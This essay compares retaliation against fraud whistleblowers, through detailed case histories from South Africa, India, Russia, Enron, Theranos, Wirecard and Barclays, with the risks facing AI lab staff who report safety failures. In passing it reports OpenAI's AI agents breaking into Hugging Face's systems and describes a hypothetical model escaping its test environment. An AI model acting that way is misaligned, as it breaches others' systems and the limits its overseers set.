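# Retaliation against fraud whistleblowers and what it predicts for AI lab employees who report safety failures

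## Whistleblowing, retaliation and how to test a precedent

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it. Many of the best-known cases concern fraud, such as an accountant finding revenue that never existed or a hospital official noticing payments to suppliers that do no work. Some of these people lost their jobs and never worked in their field again. Some went to prison, and a few died because of what they had reported. Legislatures responded by passing laws to protect whistleblowers, usually after a scandal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) traces the main American laws to the collapse of the energy company Enron, which led to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and to the 2008 financial crisis, which led to the Dodd-Frank Act.

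Employees of AI companies who have spoken up since 2024 often report a danger rather than fraud, and sometimes no law forbids it. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that some of them feared retaliation "given the history of such cases across the industry". Fraud cases have a longer history, which may help predict what will happen to such people and identify laws that might help them, but how much it can help depends on how similar the two situations are.

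An internal report goes to someone inside the organisation, such as a manager, a compliance office or the board. An external report goes to an authority, the press or another outsider. Statutes often make finer distinctions. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum protections for whistleblowers in the member states, uses "external reporting" only for reports to the competent authorities and treats publication as a separate category. A law may protect a person who reports to a regulator but not one who goes to a journalist.

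Many whistleblowers report both internally and externally. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 well-known cases from 1978 to 2020. Half of the first reports were internal, but at least 83% of the last ones were external, so going outside was often a second attempt. It can also be unclear whether someone has gone outside at all. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, it said they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The three replied that their dealings with outsiders were part of their jobs, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), an opinion piece by Koch with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah.

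Corruption Watch (2022), a South African anti-corruption organisation, uses a wider definition of whistleblower that includes suppliers, customers and members of the public. The narrower definition, limited to insiders, suits a study of retaliation at work, provided that "insider" includes contractors. The legal research group LawAI notes in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that AI companies frequently hire contractors for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

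### What staff at a frontier developer can see

A frontier developer, or AI lab, is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, lists models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek among its examples. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines the term more narrowly, as a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026 LawAI knew of only two companies that had publicly passed that threshold, OpenAI and xAI.

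The signatories of the 2024 letter said AI companies keep to themselves what their systems can and cannot do, how well the safeguards work, and how likely different kinds of harm are. An index cited by Bommasani and colleagues supports this. It scored 14 major developers in 2024 on how much they told the public, and the average was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures taken against them. Outsiders often could not tell whether a developer restricted access to its model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. They also might not know how long outside testers had to examine a model before release, who paid them, or what the developer allowed them to say.

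The gap is widest for systems that a company uses internally but has not released, since the public cannot examine them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that threats from internal use can spread to society, and recommends that companies share information with selected outsiders. SB 53 partly does this by requiring the largest developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. However, those summaries are confidential, and developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or security.

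AI companies can also keep incidents private for a while. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Koch and co-authors, who advocate for AI whistleblowers, report that OpenAI disclosed this only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." Until an incident becomes public, employees are the people most likely to know about it.

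Whistleblowing tends to work well where insiders know far more than outsiders, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But one employee rarely sees everything. An engineer may know that a test failed without knowing that another team has fixed the problem. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) lists loyalty to colleagues and fear of retaliation as reasons why people who do know of a problem may keep quiet.

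### Forms of retaliation, from mild to severe

Retaliation means harming someone because they reported a problem. The motive is hard to prove, because an employer seldom admits to it and may offer a pretext, a stated reason that hides the real one. An employee may also have both reported a danger and broken a rule, so the timing of a dismissal proves little by itself. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues remark that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case.

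Exclusion is the mildest form of retaliation. Colleagues stop inviting the whistleblower to meetings, a manager gives the interesting work to someone else, and a bad performance review follows. The European Union lists ostracism, negative assessments, withheld training and even psychiatric referrals among the forms of retaliation that member states must prohibit. An employer can easily deny that any of these acts is retaliation, and a bad review also gives it a written record to support a later dismissal.

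A dismissed employee loses their salary and can no longer check whether anyone has fixed the problem. If the employee is blacklisted, other employers in the industry also refuse to hire them, by formal agreement or by word of mouth. Beri and Baker call the AI industry relatively tight-knit, which would make word of mouth effective, but their evidence is thin and comes mostly from one insider's remarks about San Francisco gossip. They also mention Altman's claim that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Companies that compete this hard for researchers may not keep to a blacklist.

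Whistleblowers can also face lawsuits and loss of pay. A company can sue for defamation or breach of confidence, and even a weak suit means legal fees and years of worry for the defendant. Saunders, in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, separates trade secrets, which would help a competitor, from other confidential matter such as internal discussions and details of safety systems. A contract may forbid an employee to disclose either. Employees can also lose pay for work they have already done, because AI companies pay partly in equity. The first demand in the 2024 letter was that companies stop using vested equity, meaning shares or share-like units the employee has already earned, to punish criticism.

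Surveillance and threats extend retaliation beyond the workplace. Someone may follow the whistleblower, search their devices, or threaten violence. At least four of the 30 whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's study received death threats. Three of those four worked for private companies, so the risk is not limited to people who expose governments.

Imprisoning a whistleblower requires a prosecutor and a court. The charge may concern how the person obtained or released the information, whether or not the report is true. Even the European directive allows whistleblowers to be prosecuted if getting the information was a crime in itself. The most extreme form of retaliation is killing. Corruption Watch cites the case of Babita Deokaran, a South African health official, to show what whistleblowers have at stake. Gunmen shot her dead in 2021 after she had flagged suspicious hospital payments.

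Retaliation further up this scale requires more help from others. A manager acting alone can exclude someone, but a blacklist requires the cooperation of competitors, a prison sentence requires the state, and a contract killing requires a person willing to commit murder. The milder forms also seem to be more common. Beri and Baker found harassment in 27–37% of their cases, unjust dismissal in 20–30% and death threats in 13–23%, with ranges because some of the facts are unclear. Their cases come from lists of notable whistleblowers, so the worst outcomes are probably overrepresented. The scale is also rough, because an employee whose savings are mostly company shares might rather lose the job than the shares.

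### Fraud reports and safety reports

Fraud is illegal. Somebody has lost money, an accountant can usually calculate how much, and the scheme leaves invoices, ledgers and bank transfers that an investigator can check without trusting the whistleblower. A safety failure is a danger from an AI system, or a lapse in testing or guarding it, and it may break no law. The person reporting it has an argument, which is weaker evidence than a false invoice. Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter after leaving OpenAI, defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm now or could cause it in future.

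Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who saw the risk before the break-in at Hugging Face and told a government body that the model might escape its test environment. At that point there would have been no victim or loss, and an equally expert colleague might have thought the environment secure. They consider it unclear whether current American law would have protected the employee.

Bommasani and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which a company releases a model without following its own safety policy. The release may clearly create a risk without breaking any law. SB 53 has since closed part of this gap by requiring developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. Creating a danger that the framework does not address may still be lawful.

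A manager who dismisses an accountant for reporting false invoices has to explain the invoices, but one who dismisses a researcher over an unwelcome forecast can blame the researcher's poor judgement, and may do so sincerely, because competent people disagree about AI risk. The researcher may never be proved right, because if the company quietly fixes the flaw, the disaster doesn't happen and the warning looks exaggerated. The researcher may also receive no whistleblower award. The state can pay these awards from stolen funds it recovers or fines it collects, but a safety lapse that has not led to disaster produces neither unless a law attaches a fine to it.

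Fraud reports and safety reports overlap. Fraud reports often start as a suspicion, and a company that lies about its safety tests may be committing a fairly ordinary offence. SB 53, for example, forbids frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. Safety whistleblowing also predates AI labs. Safety violations made up 20% of Beri and Baker's cases and fraud 23%, and their whistleblowers include people from the nuclear industry. Those cases are closer to AI in subject, but nuclear engineers have long had detailed safety rules to point to.

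### Five questions for a precedent

A precedent here means a basis for prediction, not a binding court ruling. The prediction is only as good as the match between the old situation and the new one. If managers punish accountants who report fraud because the managers fear prison, retaliation ought to weaken where nobody faces prison.

Counting known cases cannot establish that match because of selection bias, which arises when the cases we can see differ from those we cannot. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample leaves out people whose reports went nowhere and people who never reported. Testing a precedent requires comparing causes, and five questions cover the main ones.

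1. What does the retaliator stand to lose? People take greater risks to stop a report that could ruin them, and Beri and Baker expect the high stakes of AI to give wrongdoers extra reason to retaliate. An official who steals from a hospital can lose his income and his freedom to a single report, while an AI company that has to postpone a launch loses ground to its competitors.

2. What hold does the retaliator have over the reporter? A hold is anything that the one can take from the other, such as a salary, a work visa or a good reference. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids criticism of the company, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

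3. How easily can the retaliator identify the reporter? Anonymity works only when many people could have made the same report, and a test result that six people have seen points to those six. Of the five signatories of the 2024 letter who still worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, four withheld their names.

4. How likely is it that anyone will punish the retaliator? A penalty deters only if it is probable and large enough to notice. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, a sum that LawAI thinks will not deter a company with revenue above $500 million, although a lawsuit by the employee could cost it more.

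5. Does a law cover the report? Protection depends on who is speaking and about what, as well as on whether the warning is sound. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects a government scientist who warns of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a law, but it does not cover a scientist at a private company who gives the same warning.

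## Case histories of killing and imprisonment

The motive for killing a whistleblower can be hard to establish. The person who ordered the attack may stay hidden, and the victim may have had other enemies or been killed in a robbery. Courts or official inquiries have examined the deaths of four people who had reported fraud or corruption: Babita Deokaran in South Africa, Satyendra Dubey and Shanmugam Manjunath in India, and Sergei Magnitsky in Russia. Manjunath's case is the only one in which the courts convicted the man who had a reason to silence him. In Dubey's case, the court concluded that robbers had killed him.

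### Babita Deokaran: hospital payments in South Africa

Deokaran was a senior finance official in the health department of Gauteng, the province that includes Johannesburg. In a report dated 4 August 2021, she examined purchase orders of R400,000 to R500,000, just under the amount at which stricter tender rules applied. Over four months, 63% of these orders had come from one hospital, Tembisa, although the province had larger hospitals. These figures appear in the 2025 interim findings of the Special Investigating Unit, a state body that investigates corruption. She flagged suspicious payments totalling about R850 million.

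She emailed her findings to her superior, the department's chief financial officer, and recommended a forensic investigation. About a week later she warned the chief financial officer on WhatsApp that people at Tembisa would notice the department was holding back their payments. "Our lives could be in danger," she wrote. The chief financial officer replied that she had asked the head of the department to approve an investigation. The head of department at the time denies receiving any such request. Medical Brief's *Crucial Tembisa Hospital corruption evidence stolen*, a digest of reporting by the news site News24, gives both accounts. The DA (2026), an opposition party, alleges that the chief financial officer froze R104 million of the flagged payments and later released them.

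In August 2023, six men pleaded guilty to murdering Babita Deokaran. The Citizen's *Babita Deokaran’s murderers get 6 to 22 years imprisonment* (2023) sets out the facts they admitted. In early August 2021, Khanyisani Mpungose told one of them that he needed help with a woman who was creating problems by raising issues at her workplace, without saying whom she was creating problems for. On 17 August another of the six photographed Deokaran's housing complex. The group looked for her without success on 18 and 20 August, and on 23 August they followed her home from a shopping centre. Mpungose and a second gunman fired 11 shots at her car. She died that day, 19 days after the date on her report.

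On the agreed facts, none of the six fired, though news reports often describe them as the gunmen. They drove, scouted and kept watch, and they admitted foreseeing that she might die. They received prison sentences of between six and 22 years. Mpungose never stood trial because he was killed about four months after the murder, according to the South African *Sunday Times*. The six did not know the name of the second gunman. Prosecutors therefore could not reach the two people most likely to know who paid for the attack.

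Deokaran reported under her own name through official channels, and the suppliers would have noticed as soon as their payments stopped. The public record does not show who gave Mpungose her name or how he learned what car she drove. According to Stellenbosch University, she received no protection. Mpungose believed she had bodyguards and told the others he was prepared for a shootout with them, so a guard might not have deterred him.

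The evidence for retaliation is strong but indirect. Mpungose's remark about issues at her workplace and the timing both fit her report on Tembisa, but the remark is second-hand and doesn't name a hospital. She was also one of more than 320 witnesses in a separate inquiry into purchases of protective equipment during the pandemic. Soon after the murder, the Special Investigating Unit said it could not yet link her death to that inquiry. No court has decided who ordered the killing or which of her disclosures prompted it.

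Police arrested the six within three days, and have made little progress since. Detectives did not investigate the companies she had flagged until a year after her death, once News24 had published its findings. By then her superior had reported the phone that held their messages stolen. In 2024 the police, with no leads, downgraded the search for whoever had ordered the murder, according to Medical Brief's *Tembisa corruption losses balloon to R3bn*. The acting police minister, Firoz Cachalia, denied in Parliament that procedural failures had botched the case (Dentlinger, 2026, *Cachalia denies Deokaran’s murder probe has been botched by procedural failures*). In August 2026 he said there had been no justice because the people who gained from her death "are in power and can protect themselves", but no inquiry has established this. On 24 August 2026 police were still looking for the person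 behind the killing, according to eNCA's *Hunt for Deokaran assassination mastermind still active* (2026).

The fraud investigation has gone much better. The Special Investigating Unit has identified three syndicates that took more than R2 billion from the hospital, which Bloomberg Government's *Lamborghinis Show $116 Million South Africa Hospital Graft* (2025) converts to $116 million. The unit has implicated at least 15 current and former officials and expects to finish in November 2027. In July 2026 the state took assets worth R326 million from one alleged leader, including four Lamborghinis, according to AllAfrica's *Babita's Revenge*. eNCA's *Tembisa suspect arrested* (2026) reported that police arrested another suspect at Johannesburg's main airport at the end of August. These steps were part of the fraud case and don't establish who ordered the murder.

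Her death may still have given the syndicates more time. The unit did not start work on her report until September 2022. The hospital spent R948 million on medical supplies in the financial year 2022/23 and R255 million in the next, a fall of 73% that coincided with the publication of the unit's first findings. But the murder was not the only cause of the delay. After her death, the department had auditors check just 18 of the 1,203 payments she had identified. All 18 were irregular, and the auditors asked for a wider investigation, but the department did not order one.

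The effect on other whistleblowers is also mixed. According to Medical Brief, a senior government official later received a bullet in the post, with a written demand that she secure the release of those held for the murder. But the head of the Special Investigating Unit said that people who had worked with one of the syndicates have since come forward with information about other hospitals (Eyewitness News, *The murder of Babita Deokaran and the SIU investigation*, 2025).

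### Satyendra Dubey: highway contracts in India

Dubey was an engineer at the National Highways Authority of India, where he supervised part of a project to link the country's largest cities. He found that firms that had won contracts were handing the work to small local contractors who could not do it properly, and he made one contractor rebuild several kilometres of road. In November 2002 he wrote to the prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, calling the project a "loot of public money".

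He asked for secrecy and left his name off the letter. But he feared that nobody would take an anonymous complaint seriously, so he gave his name and details on a separate sheet. The *Indian Express* reported after his death that the prime minister's office had forwarded the letter and his details to the roads ministry, which passed both to the highways authority, the organisation he was complaining about.

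About a year later, on 27 November 2003, Dubey arrived by train in the city of Gaya before dawn, found that his car had not come, and took a cycle rickshaw. Somebody shot him dead on the way home. Many Indians assumed that the contractors were responsible, and public anger led the government to set up a procedure in 2004 for receiving whistleblowers' complaints in confidence.

The Central Bureau of Investigation, India's federal police agency, concluded instead that local criminals had shot Dubey when he resisted a robbery. In March 2010 a court in Patna accepted this and sentenced three men to life imprisonment. Dubey's brother said the three were innocent and the real culprits had escaped. Two other men had died of poisoning in early 2004, soon after the bureau questioned them, which added to the suspicion.

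The finding that Dubey was killed in a robbery is plausible. He was alone in a rickshaw at that hour, which made him an easy target, and a contractor who wanted to stop the letter would have been a year too late. Revenge, or fear of what Dubey might report next, could explain the delay, but no court has found evidence of either. His case is weak evidence that whistleblowers get killed, but solid evidence that an office can expose a person who has asked it for secrecy.

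### Shanmugam Manjunath: adulterated fuel in India

Manjunath was a sales officer for Indian Oil, a state-owned company, in Uttar Pradesh in northern India. His job included inspecting the filling stations that sold its fuel. Some dealers mixed subsidised kerosene into diesel and kept the difference in price. In 2005 he caught a station in the town of Gola Gokarannath selling adulterated fuel and had its sales suspended. He went back to inspect the reopened station on 19 November and was shot dead there, aged 27. Police found his body in the back of his own car, with two of the station's employees in the front.

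He fits the definition of a whistleblower only loosely, because he worked for the filling station's supplier rather than the station itself, and reported the station to his employer. His identity was never a secret, since he carried out the inspections himself. Accounts place the murder weeks or a few months after the first sanction.

The killer had used no intermediary, and the courts easily found a motive. In March 2007 a trial court convicted eight men and sentenced Pawan Kumar Mittal, who ran the station, to death. The High Court commuted this to life imprisonment in 2009 and acquitted two of the others, and in 2015 the Supreme Court of India upheld the life sentences of the remaining six. Former students of Manjunath's business school had campaigned and raised money for the case, which may have helped it proceed. Campaigners also blamed a wider "oil mafia" that protected dishonest dealers,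 but the courts did not trace the murder to anyone above Mittal.

### Sergei Magnitsky: a tax refund in Russia

Magnitsky was a tax adviser at a Moscow firm that worked for Hermitage Capital, an investment fund run by Bill Browder. In June 2007 police searched the offices of both and took the seals and corporate documents of three Hermitage subsidiaries. Other people then registered themselves as the subsidiaries' owners. In December 2007 they applied for a refund of 5.4 billion roubles (about $230 million) in tax that the companies had paid, and the tax authorities approved it almost at once.

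Magnitsky described the scheme to state investigators in June and October 2008, under his own name. His statements mentioned two Interior Ministry officers connected with the searches. Browder presents him as the man who exposed a theft by officials, but *Der Spiegel* argued in 2019 that the interview records contain no direct accusation against the officers. Hermitage had complained to the authorities before he did.

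Police arrested him on 24 November 2008, about seven weeks after the October interview, on a charge of helping Hermitage evade tax. He became seriously ill in detention. He died in a Moscow remand prison on 16 November 2009, aged 37, after being held for almost a year without trial.

In 2011 the Russian president's human rights council concluded that officers implicated by Sergei Magnitsky had taken part in the case against him, and that guards had probably beaten him shortly before he died. In *Magnitskiy and Others v. Russia* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for ill-treatment by guards, for denying him important medical care and so failing to protect his life, and for keeping him in detention without sufficient reasons. It rejected the complaint that the arrest itself was arbitrary, because the tax inquiry had begun well before he made his allegations and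 the investigators had grounds to suspect him.

That ruling makes it harder to see the whole affair as retaliation from the start. The length and cruelty of the detention are easier to explain as retaliation than the arrest is, though callousness was common in Russian prisons and could explain much of it too. Nobody has gone to prison for Magnitsky's death. A Russian court acquitted the one official who stood trial, a deputy head of another Moscow prison where Magnitsky had been held. In 2013, more than three years after Magnitsky died, a court convicted him of tax evasion. One of the two officers sued Browder for libel in London. The judge threw out the claim in 2013 because the officer had too little connection with England, but he also found that Browder had set out no facts tying the officer to torture or murder.

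### Conditions that the cases share

The people exposed in these cases were receiving money they had no right to, and some of them had the means to use violence. Deokaran threatened to cut off payments for goods that, according to the Special Investigating Unit, the hospital never received. SABC News reported that the men convicted of killing her worked in the taxi industry, which the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime has linked to a large share of South Africa's contract killings. Someone in Johannesburg with money and the right contacts could hire a team of killers within days. In Russia, the officers Magnitsky had mentioned belonged to a ministry that could arrest people.

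All four were also known to the people they reported. Deokaran and Manjunath reported openly as part of their jobs, Magnitsky gave a formal statement, and Dubey lost his anonymity when officials passed on his details. A promise of secrecy can also fail later. Marius van der Merwe, a former policeman, testified to a South African commission of inquiry under the codename "Witness D". Gunmen killed him outside his home in December 2025, not long after he testified.

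Killing a whistleblower makes most sense for the people under investigation when the inquiry is unfinished and depends on that person. Deokaran's case fits this well, since she had done only a preliminary analysis and was pressing for a full one. Manjunath's case also fits, because he died in the middle of an inspection. Magnitsky's case fits less well, because Hermitage had other lawyers and had already filed complaints, although a jailed witness can still be pressured to withdraw his evidence. Dubey's case also fits less well, because the government had already had his letter for a year.

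"Weak policing" is too vague a description, because the police in two of these cases worked quickly. They caught Deokaran's attackers in three days and Manjunath's killers almost immediately. But the person behind Deokaran's murder was separated from the six attackers by an intermediary, Mpungose, and the investigators never got past him. Mittal had no intermediary and spent years in prison. Someone considering ordering a killing cares about his own chance of punishment, and a high arrest rate for hired men does little to raise it.

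These conditions come from a handful of cases chosen because the person died, which is severe selection bias. Such cases prove that whistleblowers do get killed and show how it can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Nobody knows how many officials in Gauteng or Uttar Pradesh have reported comparable fraud under similar conditions and come to no harm. That group could be large, given that the protective-equipment inquiry had at least 320 witnesses. The number of killings is also uncertain, because some murders are mistaken for robberies or accidents and some fatal robberies are mistaken for assassinations.

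### Large frauds without violence

Far larger frauds in the United States and Europe have ended without an attack on the person who reported them. Sherron Watkins warned the chairman of Enron about its accounts in 2001. Cynthia Cooper, head of internal audit at the telecoms company WorldCom, took evidence of $3.8 billion in false accounting to the board's audit committee in 2002. The executives concerned knew who had reported them, and some later received prison sentences of more than 20 years, but neither woman suffered violence. Large sums, a known reporter and the prospect of prison are therefore not enough on their own to lead to violence.

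Two differences from the Tembisa case seem to matter most. WorldCom's executives had spent their careers in lawful business and probably had no idea how to find a killer, and looking for one could have exposed them. Killing Cooper would also have achieved little, because the false entries were in the company's ledgers, her team had seen them, and outside auditors and regulators could check them without her. An executive already facing a fraud charge would have added the risk of a life sentence.

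The Danish bank Danske is a harder test because criminals were very probably involved. About €200 billion passed through its small Estonian branch between 2007 and 2015, much of it suspicious money from Russia and other former Soviet states. Howard Wilkinson, a manager there, reported false accounts to head office in December 2013, and nobody attacked him. His superiors knew who he was, but the press did not name him until 2018, after the bank had closed the business. The customers with the most to lose may not have known whom to blame before then. If so, a whistleblower's safety depends more on whether dangerous people learn the name than on full anonymity.

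Such killings also happen in wealthy countries with working courts. A car bomb killed Daphne Caruana Galizia in Malta in 2017, and a gunman shot Ján Kuciak and his fiancée dead in Slovakia in 2018. Both journalists had been writing about corruption linking businessmen and politicians. They were not whistleblowers, but their deaths suggest that the type of network under scrutiny predicts the danger better than the country's income does.

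On this evidence, an AI company's managers look much more like WorldCom's than like the Tembisa syndicates. They have lawful incomes and a lot to lose, and several colleagues can usually confirm what one researcher reports about a failed safety test. The company's restraint would not protect an employee whose report threatened someone outside it, such as a criminal group using its models or a foreign intelligence service stealing them, so the risk there would be higher.

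Only the state can jail a whistleblower, so the people he exposes must control the police or persuade a prosecutor to act. In Magnitsky's case, they came close to controlling the police. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who told the American authorities how the Swiss bank UBS helped its clients evade tax, went to prison in 2010 for his own part in the scheme, not on the orders of UBS. An American AI company cannot order an arrest either. It can accuse a former employee of stealing trade secrets, which is a federal crime, but a prosecutor with no stake in the company would have to decide whether the accusation was sound.

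## Case histories of intimidation and ruined careers inside companies

Companies that punish whistleblowers mostly use people they already employ or can easily hire, such as managers, lawyers and private investigators. Enron, Theranos, Wirecard, Barclays and Wells Fargo each used a different method. Their cases are unusually well documented because each led to a scandal, a trial or a fine. Some of the evidence is sworn testimony or a regulator's findings, but some is only the whistleblower's own account.

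### Enron: legal advice on a dismissal

Sherron Watkins, a vice president at Enron, wrote anonymously to its chairman, Kenneth Lay, on 14 August 2001. She had found that financial entities called Raptors owed Enron more than $700 million, backed only by Enron's own falling shares. According to her testimony in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002), she understood the Raptors belonged to a partnership run by Andrew Fastow, Enron's finance chief and her boss. She had not confronted him because she expected to lose her job for it. Two days after sending the letter she discussed it with the head of human resources, and on 22 August she met Lay and asked for a transfer away from Fastow.

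Two days after that meeting, Carl Jordan, a lawyer at Enron's outside law firm, Vinson & Elkins, emailed the company advice headed *Confidential Employee Matter* (Jordan, 2001). He recommended granting her the transfer, keeping her pay and duties comparable, and telling the people she had accused not to treat her adversely. Enron had also asked about the risks of firing employees who report improper accounting. Jordan wrote that "Texas law does not currently protect corporate whistleblowers," though he thought the state's supreme court might rule differently in another case.

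Jordan saw other risks in dismissing her. She could claim that Enron had fired her for refusing to take part in something illegal, and Texas law did forbid firing someone for that reason. Her lawyers could then demand the company's accounting records, and a jury would decide the case. She might also go to a government agency, which could cause trouble even if her allegations had no merit. Jordan suggested giving her a named officer to contact if she felt anyone was retaliating. He advised against this if there was any chance that Enron would later dismiss her over the report, for instance after deciding that she had made it in bad faith.

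On 30 August Watkins learned that Fastow knew what she had done. The head of human resources told her that Fastow wanted to fire her and seize her computer. Human resources let her copy her files to a new laptop before handing Fastow the old one. Enron moved her to another department, and she still worked there in February 2002, two months after the company filed for bankruptcy.

Vinson & Elkins also investigated her allegations, although she had warned Lay that the firm had approved some of the deals. One of its partners testified in 2006 that office gossip had fuelled many of her concerns and that he had found no evidence of Enron seeking to retaliate, according to Graczyk's Associated Press report *Outside law firm probed complaints*. A spokesman for the House committee called Jordan's advice "the ultimate in skullduggery", Fox News reported. That seems too harsh, because a company can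 ask about a legal risk without intending to take it. The email is better evidence of what might restrain an employer when the law gives the employee little protection. Jordan worried mainly about the cost of a trial and what it would expose, and an AI company with embarrassing safety records might worry about the same things if a dismissed researcher could take it to open court. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has since given federal protection to employees who report fraud at listed companies.

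### Theranos: investigators and threatened lawsuits

Theranos, a Silicon Valley start-up, claimed its machines could run blood tests on a finger prick of blood. Tyler Shultz worked there for eight months, and his grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, sat on the board. On 11 April 2014, Tyler emailed the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, to complain that the company had doctored research and ignored failed quality checks. Holmes forwarded the email to the company's president, Sunny Balwani, who belittled Tyler's grasp of basic mathematics and laboratory science, according to KFF Health News' *The Man Who First Blew The Whistle On Theranos*. Tyler also contacted New York regulators under an alias. Erika Cheung, another laboratory employee, filed a separate complaint with regulators, and both later spoke to John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal*.

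Theranos used the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner to try to identify Carreyrou's sources. Cheung testified at Holmes's trial that a man waited all day in a car at her new workplace to hand her a letter from the firm, which accused her of stealing trade secrets and defaming the company (BNN Bloomberg (2021)). Theranos paid private investigators $150,000 for a project named after her and Shultz, according to company accounts made public at the trial and reported by ABC News in My Central Oregon's *Elizabeth Holmes criminal trial dominated by allegations of deception and intimidation*. Fortune (2023) reported that Holmes had approved the surveillance and that Shultz became so frightened that he slept with a knife.

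Lawyers for Theranos accused Shultz of breaking his non-disclosure agreement and pressed him to name other whistleblowers. He and his family spent more than $400,000 on legal fees, according to KQED. His grandfather at first believed Holmes rather than him. Shultz recalled in NPR's *Theranos whistleblower celebrated Elizabeth Holmes verdict by 'popping champagne'* (2022) that his grandfather never apologised, but later told him he had done the right thing.

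Holmes testified that she had pursued Cheung "to stop her from disclosing trade secrets", according to Courthouse News. Theranos may well have had some secrets worth protecting, but regulators could learn that its tests were failing without seeing the design of its machine. Cheung put the failure rate in March 2014 at about one in four. Holmes also conceded that she had "mishandled" the response to the newspaper's reporting.

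Cheung's complaint led to an investigation, after which regulators banned Holmes for two years from running a laboratory and Theranos withdrew or corrected tens of thousands of test results. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors, and a judge later sentenced her to more than 11 years in prison. The conviction did not cover her treatment of the whistleblowers. Shultz later founded a biotechnology company, so the campaign against him did not end his career.

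Of the five companies, Theranos most resembles an AI lab. It was young and privately held, its staff were technical, and outsiders could not easily examine its product.

### Wirecard: a forced resignation and suspected surveillance

Pav Gill joined Wirecard, a German payments company, in September 2017 as its first in-house lawyer for Asia-Pacific. Within months, two employees told him that colleagues were falsifying the accounts. An internal inquiry soon found that staff had faked contracts and invoices. Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, who was responsible for the Asian business, then took control of the inquiry. Gill gave this account to the *Financial Times* in an interview that the *NZ Herald* also published.

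In September 2018 Wirecard asked him to attend a presentation in Jakarta. He refused because an executive he had implicated had boasted that his wife's family knew drug lords, according to Singapore Management University (2023). Days later the company made him choose between resigning with a good reference and being fired. He resigned and took some incriminating data with him "just as a shield".

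Gill says he then lost out on jobs because of bad references. He noticed people following him and his mother. In some interviews, chief executives spent hours asking about Wirecard, and he took this as an attempt to make him break his non-disclosure agreement (Fraud Conference News' *What We Can Learn From the Wirecard Whistleblower* (2021)). That suspicion is hard to check, since any employer might ask why a lawyer had left after a year.

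The surveillance is more plausible because Matthew Earl, an investor who bet against Wirecard's shares, described the same thing. Earl co-wrote an anonymous report in 2016 alleging wrongdoing at Wirecard. He told Sumaira FH (2022), in *Surveillance, Hacking*, that within months the company had identified him, put him under surveillance and begun trying to hack his email.

The pressure on Gill seems to have backfired. He had been willing to start another job and forget the affair, but his mother contacted the *Financial Times* in October 2018. After the newspaper published its first story, Wirecard's chief executive, Markus Braun, told analysts that "somebody with malicious intent" might have leaked the documents. Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably did not exist. By 2021 Gill was chief legal officer of a digital-assets company.

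### Barclays: the search for an anonymous author

On 21 June 2016 a director of the British bank Barclays received a letter signed "John Q. Public", who claimed to be a shareholder. It criticised the hiring of a senior employee and the role of the chief executive, Jes Staley, in handling concerns about the same man at a previous employer. Three days later a similar letter, supposedly from a group of staff, arrived at the bank's New York office.

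Staley believed the shareholder letter was a malicious attack by someone outside the bank. On 28 June he asked the bank's security team to find out who had written it. The next day senior colleagues told him to stop, and he did. On 8 July the compliance department told him that the allegations about recruitment appeared to be unsubstantiated. He wrongly concluded that the bank no longer regarded the letter as whistleblowing, and on 11 July he told the security team that he had clearance to resume. The *Final Notice* (2018) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of Britain's two main bank regulators, gives this chronology.

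The security team sent the envelope to a Barclays employee in the United States, whose contacts worked out when and where the sender had bought the postage, and for how much. The team then tried to get video footage of the purchase but failed. On 3 August it told Staley that it could not identify the author. He asked whether there was any way to reply to the person.

Barclays had a legitimate interest in stopping false and malicious letters, and its policy let it unmask the author of one, but only after the whistleblowing team had established that the letter was both false and malicious. An unsubstantiated allegation may still be true, and Staley thought some of the older claims about the employee were correct. He was also the wrong person to judge the letter because it was partly about him.

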